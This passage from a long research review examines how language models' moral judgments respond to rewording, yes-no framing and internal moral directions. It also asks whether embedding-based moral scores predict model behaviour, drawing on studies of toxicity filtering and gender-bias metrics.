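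The published averages for each item show the same pattern. After the rewording, people's average rating changed sign on eight items, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign on none. Its new ratings correlate with people's at only 0.06 among the 14 items that began as bad acts and 0.09 among the 16 that began as good acts. The remaining agreement comes from the gap in ratings between the originally good and originally bad acts, which the rewording narrowed but did not close for people.

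Even so, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by more than a point between the two versions on four items, including the traps and a case in which Person X copies a classmate's notes about an exam instead of the answer sheet. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as far as people's did. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text and not of meaning. That is close to right for GPT-4o-mini in this set-up, but too strong for Llama and Centaur.

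### How far the objections reach

Some of the reworded items are absurd. In them, Person X closes a lift door on an "elderly mosquito", offers to paint a neighbour's dog, or stops his wife "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". A model might treat such a phrase as a mistake and rate the sentence the writer probably meant. To prevent this, Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that strange words were not errors. More importantly, the items about the convicted prisoners, the briefcase and the marathon are ordinary, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of them barely changed.

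People also disagreed more about the new items, with the average standard deviation of their ratings rising from about 1.6 to 2.2. Some seem to have missed the changes, since the average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection was a clearly positive 1.76. But with nearly 190 people in each group, the averages are precise to within a few tenths of a point, so disagreement can't produce a shift of 2.20. Still, an average such as −1.35 for freeing the rightfully convicted may match few people's ratings, and a model that agreed with the minority who approved would count as wrong.

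The prompt is a better reason for doubt. The researchers followed Dillion and colleagues in showing each model example scenarios with ratings before the new items, while people saw none. If clear good and bad deeds dominated the examples, they may have encouraged the models to sort new sentences by their resemblance to those deeds. A run without examples would show how much the examples matter.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which was small even when it was released, date from 2024. Searches found no rerun of the 30 items on models from 2026, so the result can't support a general claim about what current models do when one word reverses the meaning of an act.

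### When only the telling changes

For newer models, most of the evidence comes from paraphrase tests. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same yes-or-no judgment for both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The sample is small, and a model that responded as little to new wording as GPT-4o-mini would pass this test easily.

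A much larger study found that models' verdicts were stable under small edits but not under larger ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They had another model rewrite the posts, and four models from 2024 and 2025 judged who was to blame. Changing an irrelevant detail, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. Chance could explain that, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they were given the same post again. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3 per cent of the verdicts.

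How the question was asked mattered at least as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unedited posts. When the researchers gave the models only the post, with no instruction to judge, 55 per cent changed. Part of that 55 per cent is measurement error, because a separate model had to sort free-form advice into categories of blame, and two people doing the same sorting agreed only 66 per cent of the time. But the share of answers that blamed the narrator also fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, which suggests that the models judge harshly mainly when asked to judge.

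The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped in 54 per cent of rewritten posts, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed the other person. This may explain why Madur's results look much steadier than those of Libert and colleagues, who wrote their dilemmas to have two defensible options.

Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each of their dilemmas and raised the stakes in five steps. In one dilemma, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak and must either intervene at once or wait for legal review, with stakes ranging from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. They ran nine models 100 times on every combination and recorded the action chosen, so the test measured simulated choices rather than ratings. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose one action by as much as 99 percentage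 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by more than 50 points on at least one dilemma in eight of the nine models.

The same models responded to stakes in an orderly way. In a dilemma about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale in 96 per cent of runs when the upgrade cost almost nothing and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's pension. Averaged over the paraphrases, choices moved back and forth substantially as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma. That figure somewhat overstates how well the models tracked the stakes, because a model whose choices never changed would also count as orderly. The results suggest that the models can respond to a morally important change but also react to wording that should make no difference, a pattern that fits neither pure word association nor settled judgment.

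Some wording effects have nothing to do with the moral content. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers, and they concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences did not hold. A cue word in the question can also matter, so Liga and colleagues compare models' internal features with and without one.

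### Yes-no bias

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. An earlier draft, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could reverse the decision even though the physical act stayed the same.

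The researchers repeated the comparison with conflicts from Reddit, asking whether someone was at fault for doing something and whether the same person would be at fault for not doing it. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the two forms differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Someone who asked only one of the questions could mistake a model's habit of saying "no" for a moral view.

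Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the causes of such a bias. An answer of "no" rejects a proposal, consists of a particular word and usually stands second in the list of options, and any of these could attract a model. Huang put 20 established dilemmas to ten recent models, with 1.35 million questions in all. Each dilemma sets a rule against the greater good. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favor the greater good when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the share when "no" does. Then

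stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that says "no" nine times out of ten, whatever the question, has p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.9. Its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.8. Huang also reverses the printed order of the options to separate the bias due to the word from the bias due to its position. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" then shows whether a model tends to affirm whatever the question proposes.

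Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. Apart from these effects, it had almost no preference for affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna's ordinary bias of −0.08 was indistinguishable from zero, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. An opposing bias from the words "yes" and "no" may have hidden this. Extended reasoning reduced many of these effects but didn't remove them all.

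The models do seem to have a more stable stance than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Huang had them rate each course of action on graded scales, in 24 logically equivalent forms, and the results varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the models wrote their decisions freely and other models classified them, the outcomes correlated with the graded ratings at 0.87 in the median configuration. So graded ratings, the kind that Dillion and colleagues collected, are less prone to yes-no bias than single yes-or-no answers. However, Huang kept the stories fixed, and all 20 are well known, so the stable stance could be a judgment or a well-learned record of what people usually say about these dilemmas.

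The Moral Choice Machine has a similar bias. The border between good and bad acts on its scale lies below zero, so questions in general lie closer to "No, I should not". Its templates never ask about refraining from an act, so it can't correct for the bias by comparing each question with its opposite. If an act's score is its moral value v plus a constant bias k, and the opposite question scores −v + k, half the difference between the two scores is v. But this correction works only if the encoder reverses v when the question changes from stealing to not stealing, and the findings on negation make that doubtful.

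### The test that embedding scores still need

No known study applies an embedding score to Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios. The closest result is the moral direction's accuracy on the ETHICS pairs, but that result still has no word-by-word baseline for comparison.

The 30 scenarios would allow a comparison with such a baseline, and a few are especially informative. Rescuing "an injured kitten from a tree" and rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten" use the same words, so a plain average of word vectors must give both the same score. People rated the first 3.05 and the second 0.80. Any difference between their embedding scores would show that the encoder uses word order, and a clearly lower score for the second would show that it does so as people do.

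In the shaved elder example, the size of the change in score matters as well as its direction. Suppose "shame" scores −0.7 on its own and "shave" scores 0.1. In a sentence of 13 words, a word-by-word average would rise by 0.8/13, or about 0.06. Lexical association therefore predicts a small rise in the right direction, whereas people's ratings rose by 3.42 points, or 0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1.

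The prisoner items are the best test because the score should move in opposite directions depending on whether it measures moral judgment or word association. "Wrongfully" tends to appear near negative words and "rightfully" near positive ones, so a score based on association should rise when "rightfully" replaces "wrongfully". People's ratings fell by almost four points. Researchers would need many such pairs, along with paraphrases of each to show how much the score varies with wording alone. Schröder and colleagues have published the wording and average human ratings for all 30 items, so a first attempt would need no new participants.

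## What moral directions inside language models respond to

Changing part of a language model's computation can show that this part affects moral answers, but the same part may also affect many other answers.

### Three explanations for one direction

A language model might complete the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". Liga and colleagues point out that this prompt is about morality, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A direction or component that changes the answer could respond to any of these three features. If it responds to moral content, it should matter less for judgments of bad manners or poor taste than for moral judgments. If it responds to evaluation in general, it should matter about equally for all three kinds of judgment. If it responds to the cue word, it should be active whenever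 "morally" appears, even in a sentence about the weather.

Subtracting the average hidden state for bad actions from the average for good ones doesn't separate moral content from general evaluation, because the good actions are usually also kinder, wiser and more pleasant. Contrasting moral sentences with neutral ones creates another problem if the two groups have different frames. The frame is the fixed text around the phrase of interest, such as "is morally" or "is typically". As a simplification, suppose a hidden state is the sum of a part c for the content and a part f for the frame. The difference between the two groups is then

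(c_moral + f_morally) − (c_neutral + f_typically) = (c_moral − c_neutral) + (f_morally − f_typically)

The last bracket does not depend on what the sentences describe, and it disappears only if both groups have the same frame. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the more general point that an experiment can only find components that deal with whatever differs between its prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows how a model handles the landmark, while comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation shows how the model handles the language.

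### Pairs for five kinds of norm

Liga and colleagues wrote 282 minimal pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing what the study expected, and 227 met a criterion the researchers had set in advance.

| Kind of pair | Number | Better / worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
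| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | A harvest after good / bad weather |

The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about the other four norms an average of 0.2. The separate category for manners follows Turiel's distinction between morality and convention.

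The researchers showed every pair to 14 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase ended in either "is morally" or "is". The same two sentences, about a sunny day and a flat tyre, came first so that the models would complete both endings with an evaluative word. The score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. A model's preference in a pair was the difference between the scores of the pair's two phrases.

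### Activation patching and the attention heads

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another and measures how the answer changes. Liga and colleagues patched attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the hidden state of the current one. They ran each model on "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" but replaced one head's output with its output from the "comforting" version of the prompt. If the answer becomes more positive, that head carries some of the difference between comforting and mocking. They repeated this for every head and every pair of prompts.

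In an earlier search with 73 other moral pairs, the researchers had picked ten heads per model whose effects were larger on moral pairs than on descriptive control pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. The controls ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own answer words. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that used the same frame and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03. Most of the heads had looked moral because of the controls, but this comparison doesn't show whether the frame, the answer words or the descriptive content of the controls was responsible.

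For the main test, the researchers therefore calculated shares. With e for the effect of head h on pair i,

share of head h on pair i = |e| for that head / sum of |e| over all heads

Suppose the ten heads have a combined effect of 0.06 out of 0.20 on a moral pair and 0.03 out of 0.10 on a pair about manners. The first effect is twice as large, but the share is 30 per cent in both cases, so the ratio of the shares is 1.

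Across the 14 models, the ratio of the heads' share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25. Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues had decided to treat values in that range as no meaningful preference. The heads also don't depend on the word "morally", since without it they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads.

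To check whether the search had picked the wrong heads, the researchers chose new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other norms. Choosing heads specifically for morality made almost no difference. With the cue, heads chosen on moral pairs favored moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and heads chosen on other norms favored those norms by 1.01.

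Copying a head's output shows that the head can change an answer. To test whether the models depend on the ten heads, Liga and colleagues replaced their output with its average. With the cue, this removed a median of 23 per cent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other norms. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS collection, it removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that other heads can take over when researchers disable important ones, so these figures may understate the ten heads' role.

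Another weakness of measuring heads one at a time is that it generally can't reveal whether a head's effect would stay the same if another head changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* In a well-known circuit of GPT-2, they found that the effect changed by only about 2.6 per cent of its typical size, but they did not test moral prompts. Removing all ten heads together, as Liga and colleagues did, is less exposed to this problem and leads to the same conclusion about moral and other norms.

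### A raffle and a general direction of approval

The ten heads carried about a fifth more of the effect for judgments of conduct than for descriptions of things, but this difference may not reflect a circuit for norms. Liga and colleagues then added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person without anyone's conduct being at issue, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms (ratio 1.00). With it, their share was about halfway between those for norms and for things.

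Losing a raffle is unwelcome but breaks no norm, so at least without the cue, the heads seem to respond to what is good or bad for people, or good or bad about them. That is closer to valence than to norm knowledge. This result is less certain than the main one because language models, rather than the five annotators, checked these extra pairs.

The researchers also computed directions by subtracting the average hidden state for worse versions from the average for better ones, which is the kind of direction a moral score resembles most closely. The direction from moral pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with directions from the other norms, depending on the model. The direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as close to the moral one, at 0.62 to 0.88. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions usually have a cosine near 0. Some of the difference from 1 is presumably noise,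 because even two different sets of moral pairs wouldn't give identical directions.

In all 14 models, adding a direction derived from moral and other norm pairs to the hidden state made verdicts more positive for every kind of pair. A researcher who tested only moral prompts would have seen moral verdicts become more positive and could reasonably have called it a moral direction.

### Sparse autoencoders and the word "morally"

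A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here h is the hidden state, each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. One of the autoencoders that Liga and colleagues trained has 16,384 features, and at most 64 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as theft or French text.

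Liga and colleagues searched 14 autoencoders for features that separated moral from neutral prompts and found between 37 and 222 in each. They then tested 91 such features in Llama-3.2-1B by swapping the endings of the prompts. The table gives the features' average activation.

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or a similar phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

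Changing the ending from "typically" to "morally" raises activation by 0.119 on average, about four times the 0.030 increase from changing the content from neutral to moral. Someone who saw only the activations of 0.150 for moral prompts and 0.001 for neutral ones would have concluded that the features detect morality.

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases activated the features at 70 to 99 per cent of the level for moral phrases. The features were about four fifths as active with "ethically" as with "morally", half as active with "socially" and a third as active with "logically". When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence, the features were hardly more active than with no cue. So they respond mainly to the word at the position where the researcher reads the hidden state.

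Liga and colleagues also used a better control, which led to different features. They searched for features that separated moral pairs from other norms in the same "is morally" frame. In 11 autoencoders, descriptive phrases activated these features only 9 to 40 per cent as strongly as moral phrases did, so the features do respond to content. In nearly all the autoencoders, removing them had no measurable effect on the models' preferences, though some features selected on the new pairs did have a small effect.

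Features are a limited guide to the models in any case, because the autoencoders miss most of the difference between comforting and mocking. Let d be the difference between the hidden states of the two versions and d̂ the difference between their reconstructions. The captured share is

R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

With the cue, the average was below zero in 13 of the 14 autoencoders, so assuming no difference would have been more accurate. The models may well contain moral features that these autoencoders can't represent.

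*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives a more positive account of features, which it selects by comparing moral violations with breaches of social convention in the same format. This removes most of the frame problem. In 17 of 20 cases, adding a foundation's ten best-matching features to the hidden state changed the models' answers on a moral questionnaire at least as much as adding the foundation's overall direction. But its other reported outcomes are personal values, political ideology and general knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the same features would also shift judgments of taste or prudence.

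### Knowing that a matter is moral

The models can distinguish morality from manners even if they use a shared circuit for evaluation. When Liga and colleagues ended the phrases with "is a matter of" and gave five example sentences, the models ranked the annotators' standard highest for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Without the examples, accuracy was 54 to 76 per cent.

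The models seem to represent the standard even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which words each layer was leading towards, and used these estimates to find a direction that separates moral words from words for other standards. When the prompt lacked the cue, removing or exchanging this direction weakened preferences on moral pairs by 2 to 8 per cent in most models and by 9 to 11 per cent in one. Preferences on other pairs fell less or not at all in seven of the eight models. So information about the moral standard affects moral verdicts, but only slightly in these tests.

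The pairs differ in topic as well as standard, so a model might be recognizing topics such as theft. To rule this out, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 twin pairs that kept the scenario and changed who would suffer. One contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with not fastening your own. The models gave more probability to moral words when someone else was at risk in a median of 84 per cent of the twin pairs. Their verdicts also differed more strongly for the moral version in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. Moral judgment requires this sensitivity to the victim, among other things.

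However, finding information in a component doesn't show that the component uses it. A simple classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83 per cent accuracy, but it did just as well with ten random heads.

### The shared component of moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson's August 2026 study seems to find more that is specifically moral. The average cosine is 0.26 between the directions for the moral foundations and 0.013 between those for the non-moral concepts. If all six moral directions were equally similar, each would combine a shared part with a part of its own, and the shared part would make up 26 per cent of its squared length. About a quarter of what distinguishes a care sentence from its neutral counterpart would then also distinguish a loyalty sentence from its own counterpart.

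Each direction comes from only 32 pairs of sentences, with the hidden states averaged over all words. Because each moral sentence has a closely matched neutral partner, a difference in frame can't easily explain the result. The method also doesn't seem to produce the common part by itself. In an untrained OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was only 0.06. It rose to 0.34 within the first 5,000 training steps, then slowly declined.

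The directions depend heavily on which sentences define them, though. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them in a larger OLMo model from 30 published moral vignettes, five for each foundation. For the same foundation, the direction from the original sentences and the direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within one set of sentences were more alike, with average cosines of 0.41 in the original set and 0.62 in the vignettes at the layers shown. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, a good measure should show the reverse. Five vignettes per foundation give noisy directions, and this comparison used one common pool of neutral sentences, which exaggerates the similarity within each set. Even so, a direction labelled "care" may reflect its example sentences as much as it reflects care.

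Emotional charge could also explain what the moral directions have in common. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) makes this more plausible, because its averages of hidden states for nine emotions differ mostly in valence. Such models evidently have a strong valence direction, but this does not show that the moral directions share it.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies contrast different things, so their results are compatible.

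| | Liga and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Main contrast | better and worse version of the same phrase | moral and neutral sentence |
| Comparison | prudence, manners, taste, evidence and descriptions | sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic |
| Where they read the hidden state | last word of the prompt | average over all words |
| Main gap | longer texts and larger models | other norms and emotional events |

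Liga and colleagues found that models produce approval and disapproval in much the same way whatever the norm. Reblitz-Richardson found that sentences about different moral concerns share something that distinguishes them from neutral sentences. Liga and colleagues' results on the "is a matter of" prompts suggest that models both use one mechanism for all approval and represent whether a sentence is about morality.

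The disagreement is over the word "moral-specific". Reblitz-Richardson uses it for the common part relative to the six comparison concepts, which don't include prudence, manners or good reasoning. If directions for rudeness and recklessness, built from equally well-matched pairs, also had cosines of about 0.26 with the moral directions, the common part would belong to norms in general. If directions for lost raffles and bad weather did too, the common part would be closer to valence. Either result would fit what Liga and colleagues found in the heads.

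Cho and colleagues' results suggest that pleasantness isn't the whole explanation, but the results come from prompted ratings, and the models may use different components to produce these.

### What carries over to sentence embeddings

None of these experiments used Sentence-BERT or the Universal Sentence Encoder. Liga and colleagues studied models that learned to predict the next word, while sentence encoders learn to place sentences with related meanings near each other. An encoder might separate moral norms from other norms better or worse than these language models do, so the ratio of 1.00 doesn't measure how specific Schramowski and colleagues' moral direction is.

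The cue-word problem is probably less serious for that direction. Every action goes into the same question templates, so the template wording adds nearly the same amount to each score, and the correlation with human answers hardly changed when Schramowski and colleagues entered the actions without the templates. The problem is more likely to affect scores for free text, where different writers may describe the same act with or without words such as "ethical" and "unjust".

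A more serious possibility is that the score reflects general evaluation rather than moral judgment. Schramowski and colleagues derived their direction from friendly and hostile verbs and never compared it with directions derived from skilful and clumsy acts or from polite and rude ones. Such directions nearly coincide in the language models. If they also coincide in sentence encoders, the score's correlation of 0.78 with people's answers would show that it tracks approval, but not that the approval is moral.

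Liga and colleagues have released their pairs, so researchers could test this directly. They could embed the 80 moral pairs and subtract the average worse version from the average better one, then do the same with the 107 pairs about other norms, such as those for hedges and camping trips. Scoring the actions from Schramowski and colleagues' surveys along both directions would show whether the moral pairs predict people's answers any better than the other pairs do. The twins would add a test that is hard to pass by measuring general approval alone, because leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened and leaving your own unfastened are described in almost the same words.

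A failure on these tests would count against the score but not necessarily against the encoder. The language models represented the moral standard and approval along different directions, and an encoder could do the same. A researcher would then need two numbers, one for how good or bad an act sounds and another for whether it is a moral matter at all.

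## Whether the scores predict what models choose

A model can represent approval and the moral standard without acting on either, as the models that Liga and colleagues studied seem to do. Its choices are therefore the best evidence of whether it acts on moral values or only knows the norms. If a moral score reflects a model's own judgment, it should help predict which of two acts the model will choose, especially when the right act is the less pleasant one.

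A correlation with choices is not enough, because pleasantness would probably correlate with them too. Researchers need to know what the score adds. With C for how often a model chooses an act, S for the moral score and V for pleasantness, the two predictors together explain this share of the variance in C:

R² = (r_SC² + r_VC² − 2 × r_SC × r_VC × r_SV) / (1 − r_SV²)

Suppose the score correlates with models' choices at 0.50, pleasantness correlates with them at 0.45, and the score and pleasantness correlate with each other at 0.80. Pleasantness alone explains 20.3 per cent of the variance in choices, and both together explain 25.7 per cent. Reporting only the 0.50 correlation would hide that the score adds about five percentage points to what pleasantness explains.

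The embedding scores can also be compared with prompted ratings. If a model's answer to "How wrong is this?" predicts its choices as well as the embedding scores do, the scores give no evidence of a judgment beyond the one the model reports.

If a score computed from Sentence-BERT's vectors predicted GPT-5's choices, that would show that the two models had learned similar norms from similar text. A claim about GPT-5's own judgment would require a score computed from GPT-5's hidden states.

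When a score fails to predict a model's choices, the result is harder to interpret than a successful prediction. People cheat on exams while believing that cheating is wrong, so a score could reflect a moral judgment that has little influence on what the model does. But anyone who defends a score this way can no longer use it to predict how a model will behave.

"Prediction" can mean several things. A score might help to filter text, predict which described option a model picks, or predict what a model does during a task. A score's success at one of these is only weak evidence that it will succeed at the others.

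### Filtering GPT-2's text

The best-known practical test of a moral score is a filter that Schramowski and colleagues built in 2021 for GPT-2. Before GPT-2 chose each token, the filter added each of the most likely next tokens to the text so far and scored the whole passage along the moral direction from the BERT-based encoder. It removed tokens that pushed the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five.

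The researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a public test with 100,000 openings for a model to continue. The table gives the estimated probability that at least one of several continuations is toxic, meaning its automatic toxicity rating is above 0.5.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from the test's published data | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Banned-word list, from the same data | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
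| GPT-2 in the researchers' own set-up, no filter | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Moral direction, threshold −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Moral direction, threshold 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Moral direction, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The figures usually cited are for unprompted text, where the moral-direction filter cut GPT-2's chance of producing toxic text from 0.31 to 0.07, while a banned-word list reached only 0.29. The third row is a fairer baseline because it uses the researchers' own set-up with the filter turned off. On non-toxic prompts, that set-up already produced less toxic text than the published GPT-2 data, so comparing the filter's 0.07 with the word list's 0.42 overstates the filter's advantage. The advantage is still large, since the filter removed about three quarters of the toxicity on these prompts (from 0.29 to 0.07) and the word list removed about a tenth (from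 0.47 to 0.42).

The filter also did well against stronger alternatives. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text gave 0.09 without a prompt and 0.22 on non-toxic prompts. PPLM, which adjusts GPT-2's internal activity as it generates text, gave 0.05 and 0.17, slightly better than the filter without a prompt and worse with one.

These results show that the score is useful, but they are weak evidence that it measures moral judgment. Toxic text is mostly insulting, obscene or hateful, so a filter that removed unpleasant passages would remove much of it. Schramowski and colleagues describe the threshold of 0 as one that should exclude "everything which is negative", and their examples fit that description. Given the opening "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an", GPT-2 wrote about an "employee" with the threshold at 0 and an "angel in my life" with it at 0.5, which is more pleasant but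 not more ethical.

A banned-word list is a poor stand-in for pleasantness because it can't take context into account. The missing comparison is with a pleasantness axis from the same encoder, applied to the same whole passages. If that axis filtered toxic text equally well, the result would not be evidence of anything specific to morality.

The toxicity figures also don't count the harmless text that a filter removes. Eating meat and having a gun for self-defence both score below even the most lenient threshold. The test also doesn't predict GPT-2's choices. Another model's vectors limited what GPT-2 could write, so the drop in toxicity measures the filter's effect rather than GPT-2's values.

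### When bias scores failed to predict bias

Research on gender bias is a closer precedent because it concerns whether an embedding score predicts the behavior of a system that uses the same embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the word embedding association test. They counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used the test or its sentence version, and knew of none that had checked whether lowering the score makes applications fairer.

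The researchers trained word vectors with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made the vectors more or less biased in two ways. They removed selected sentences from the training text, or they moved finished vectors, such as those for "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or further apart. After each change, they recomputed the association score, trained an application on the vectors and measured the application's bias. They trained hundreds of models across English and Spanish.

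One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. A biased system makes more mistakes when the sentence has "she" instead. The other was hate speech detection, where bias meant the difference in performance between groups of targets, such as men and women. The researchers compared precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

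The association score was not a dependable predictor, because it did not rise with the application's bias in every condition. For English coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings came from word2vec, but no significant correlation when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, they had no overall relation. When bias was measured by recall, this overall result combined two opposite trends: the correlation was positive when the researchers had adjusted the vectors after training and negative when they had changed the training text. For Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation overall.

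Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised engineers to test applications directly, but they still considered the association test a good way to describe bias in human writing. If the same is true of moral scores, they could be informative about writers' attitudes even if they don't predict how a system behaves.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the earlier comparison had mixed different kinds of bias. Some of its word lists paired men with mathematics and women with the arts, but the coreference test is about jobs. They therefore took word lists from the applications' test data and repeated the analysis with 45 sets of vectors. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the association score and gender bias in each application.

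| Word lists | Coreference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists from the application's test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made the score a strong predictor of coreference bias but hardly helped with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. Coreference bias depends on links between particular words, such as "she" and "secretary", which the score also measures. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends on the whole message, since people also use hateful words to report or condemn abuse. Moral choices are more like hate speech, because the presence of a word such as "kill" isn't enough to tell whether an act is wrong.

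The score might be worse at ranking ordinary word vectors, because the high correlations came from vectors in which Katô and Miyao had deliberately strengthened or weakened the links between jobs and gender. Ordinary vectors differ in many other ways. A system can also be unfair when its association score is 0. At that score, the coreference system still performed about 0.1 better on stereotypical sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

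Studies of language models found similar results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models and found that one variant of the association test correlated strongly with bias in classifying people's occupations, while other measures correlated less strongly. With only five models, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in the same kind of task. When the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset from the task's, the measure and the bias shared only 2.5 per cent of their variance, a correlation of about 0.16.

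A fair test of a moral score needs seed verbs that match the topic of the choices. Seeds such as "smile" and "hug" can't be expected to predict choices about tax fraud, so a failure with those seeds would prove little. But if the seeds and the choices share vocabulary, word association alone may produce a correlation. Researchers could keep the topic the same and change the wording, for example by building the score from descriptions of embezzlement and testing it on choices about padded invoices.

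### Choosing between described options

For their MoralChoice survey (2023), Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 language models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. They varied the wording of the question and estimated how often each model would choose each action. In the 687 scenarios with a clear answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the commonsense action. In the 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models were uncertain, though some had clear preferences.

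The clear scenarios would be an easy test for a moral score. If nearly every model stops for the pedestrian, any score that ranks stopping above continuing to drive will predict that choice, whatever the score measures. The ambiguous scenarios could be more informative, but only for models whose preferences are stable enough to predict.

In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released AIRiskDilemmas and used a model's choices across many dilemmas to infer how it ranks values such as care. These rankings helped predict risky behavior both in the dilemmas and on a separate safety test. A summary of a model's values can therefore help predict its behavior, but this summary comes from the model's earlier choices, not from distances between vectors.

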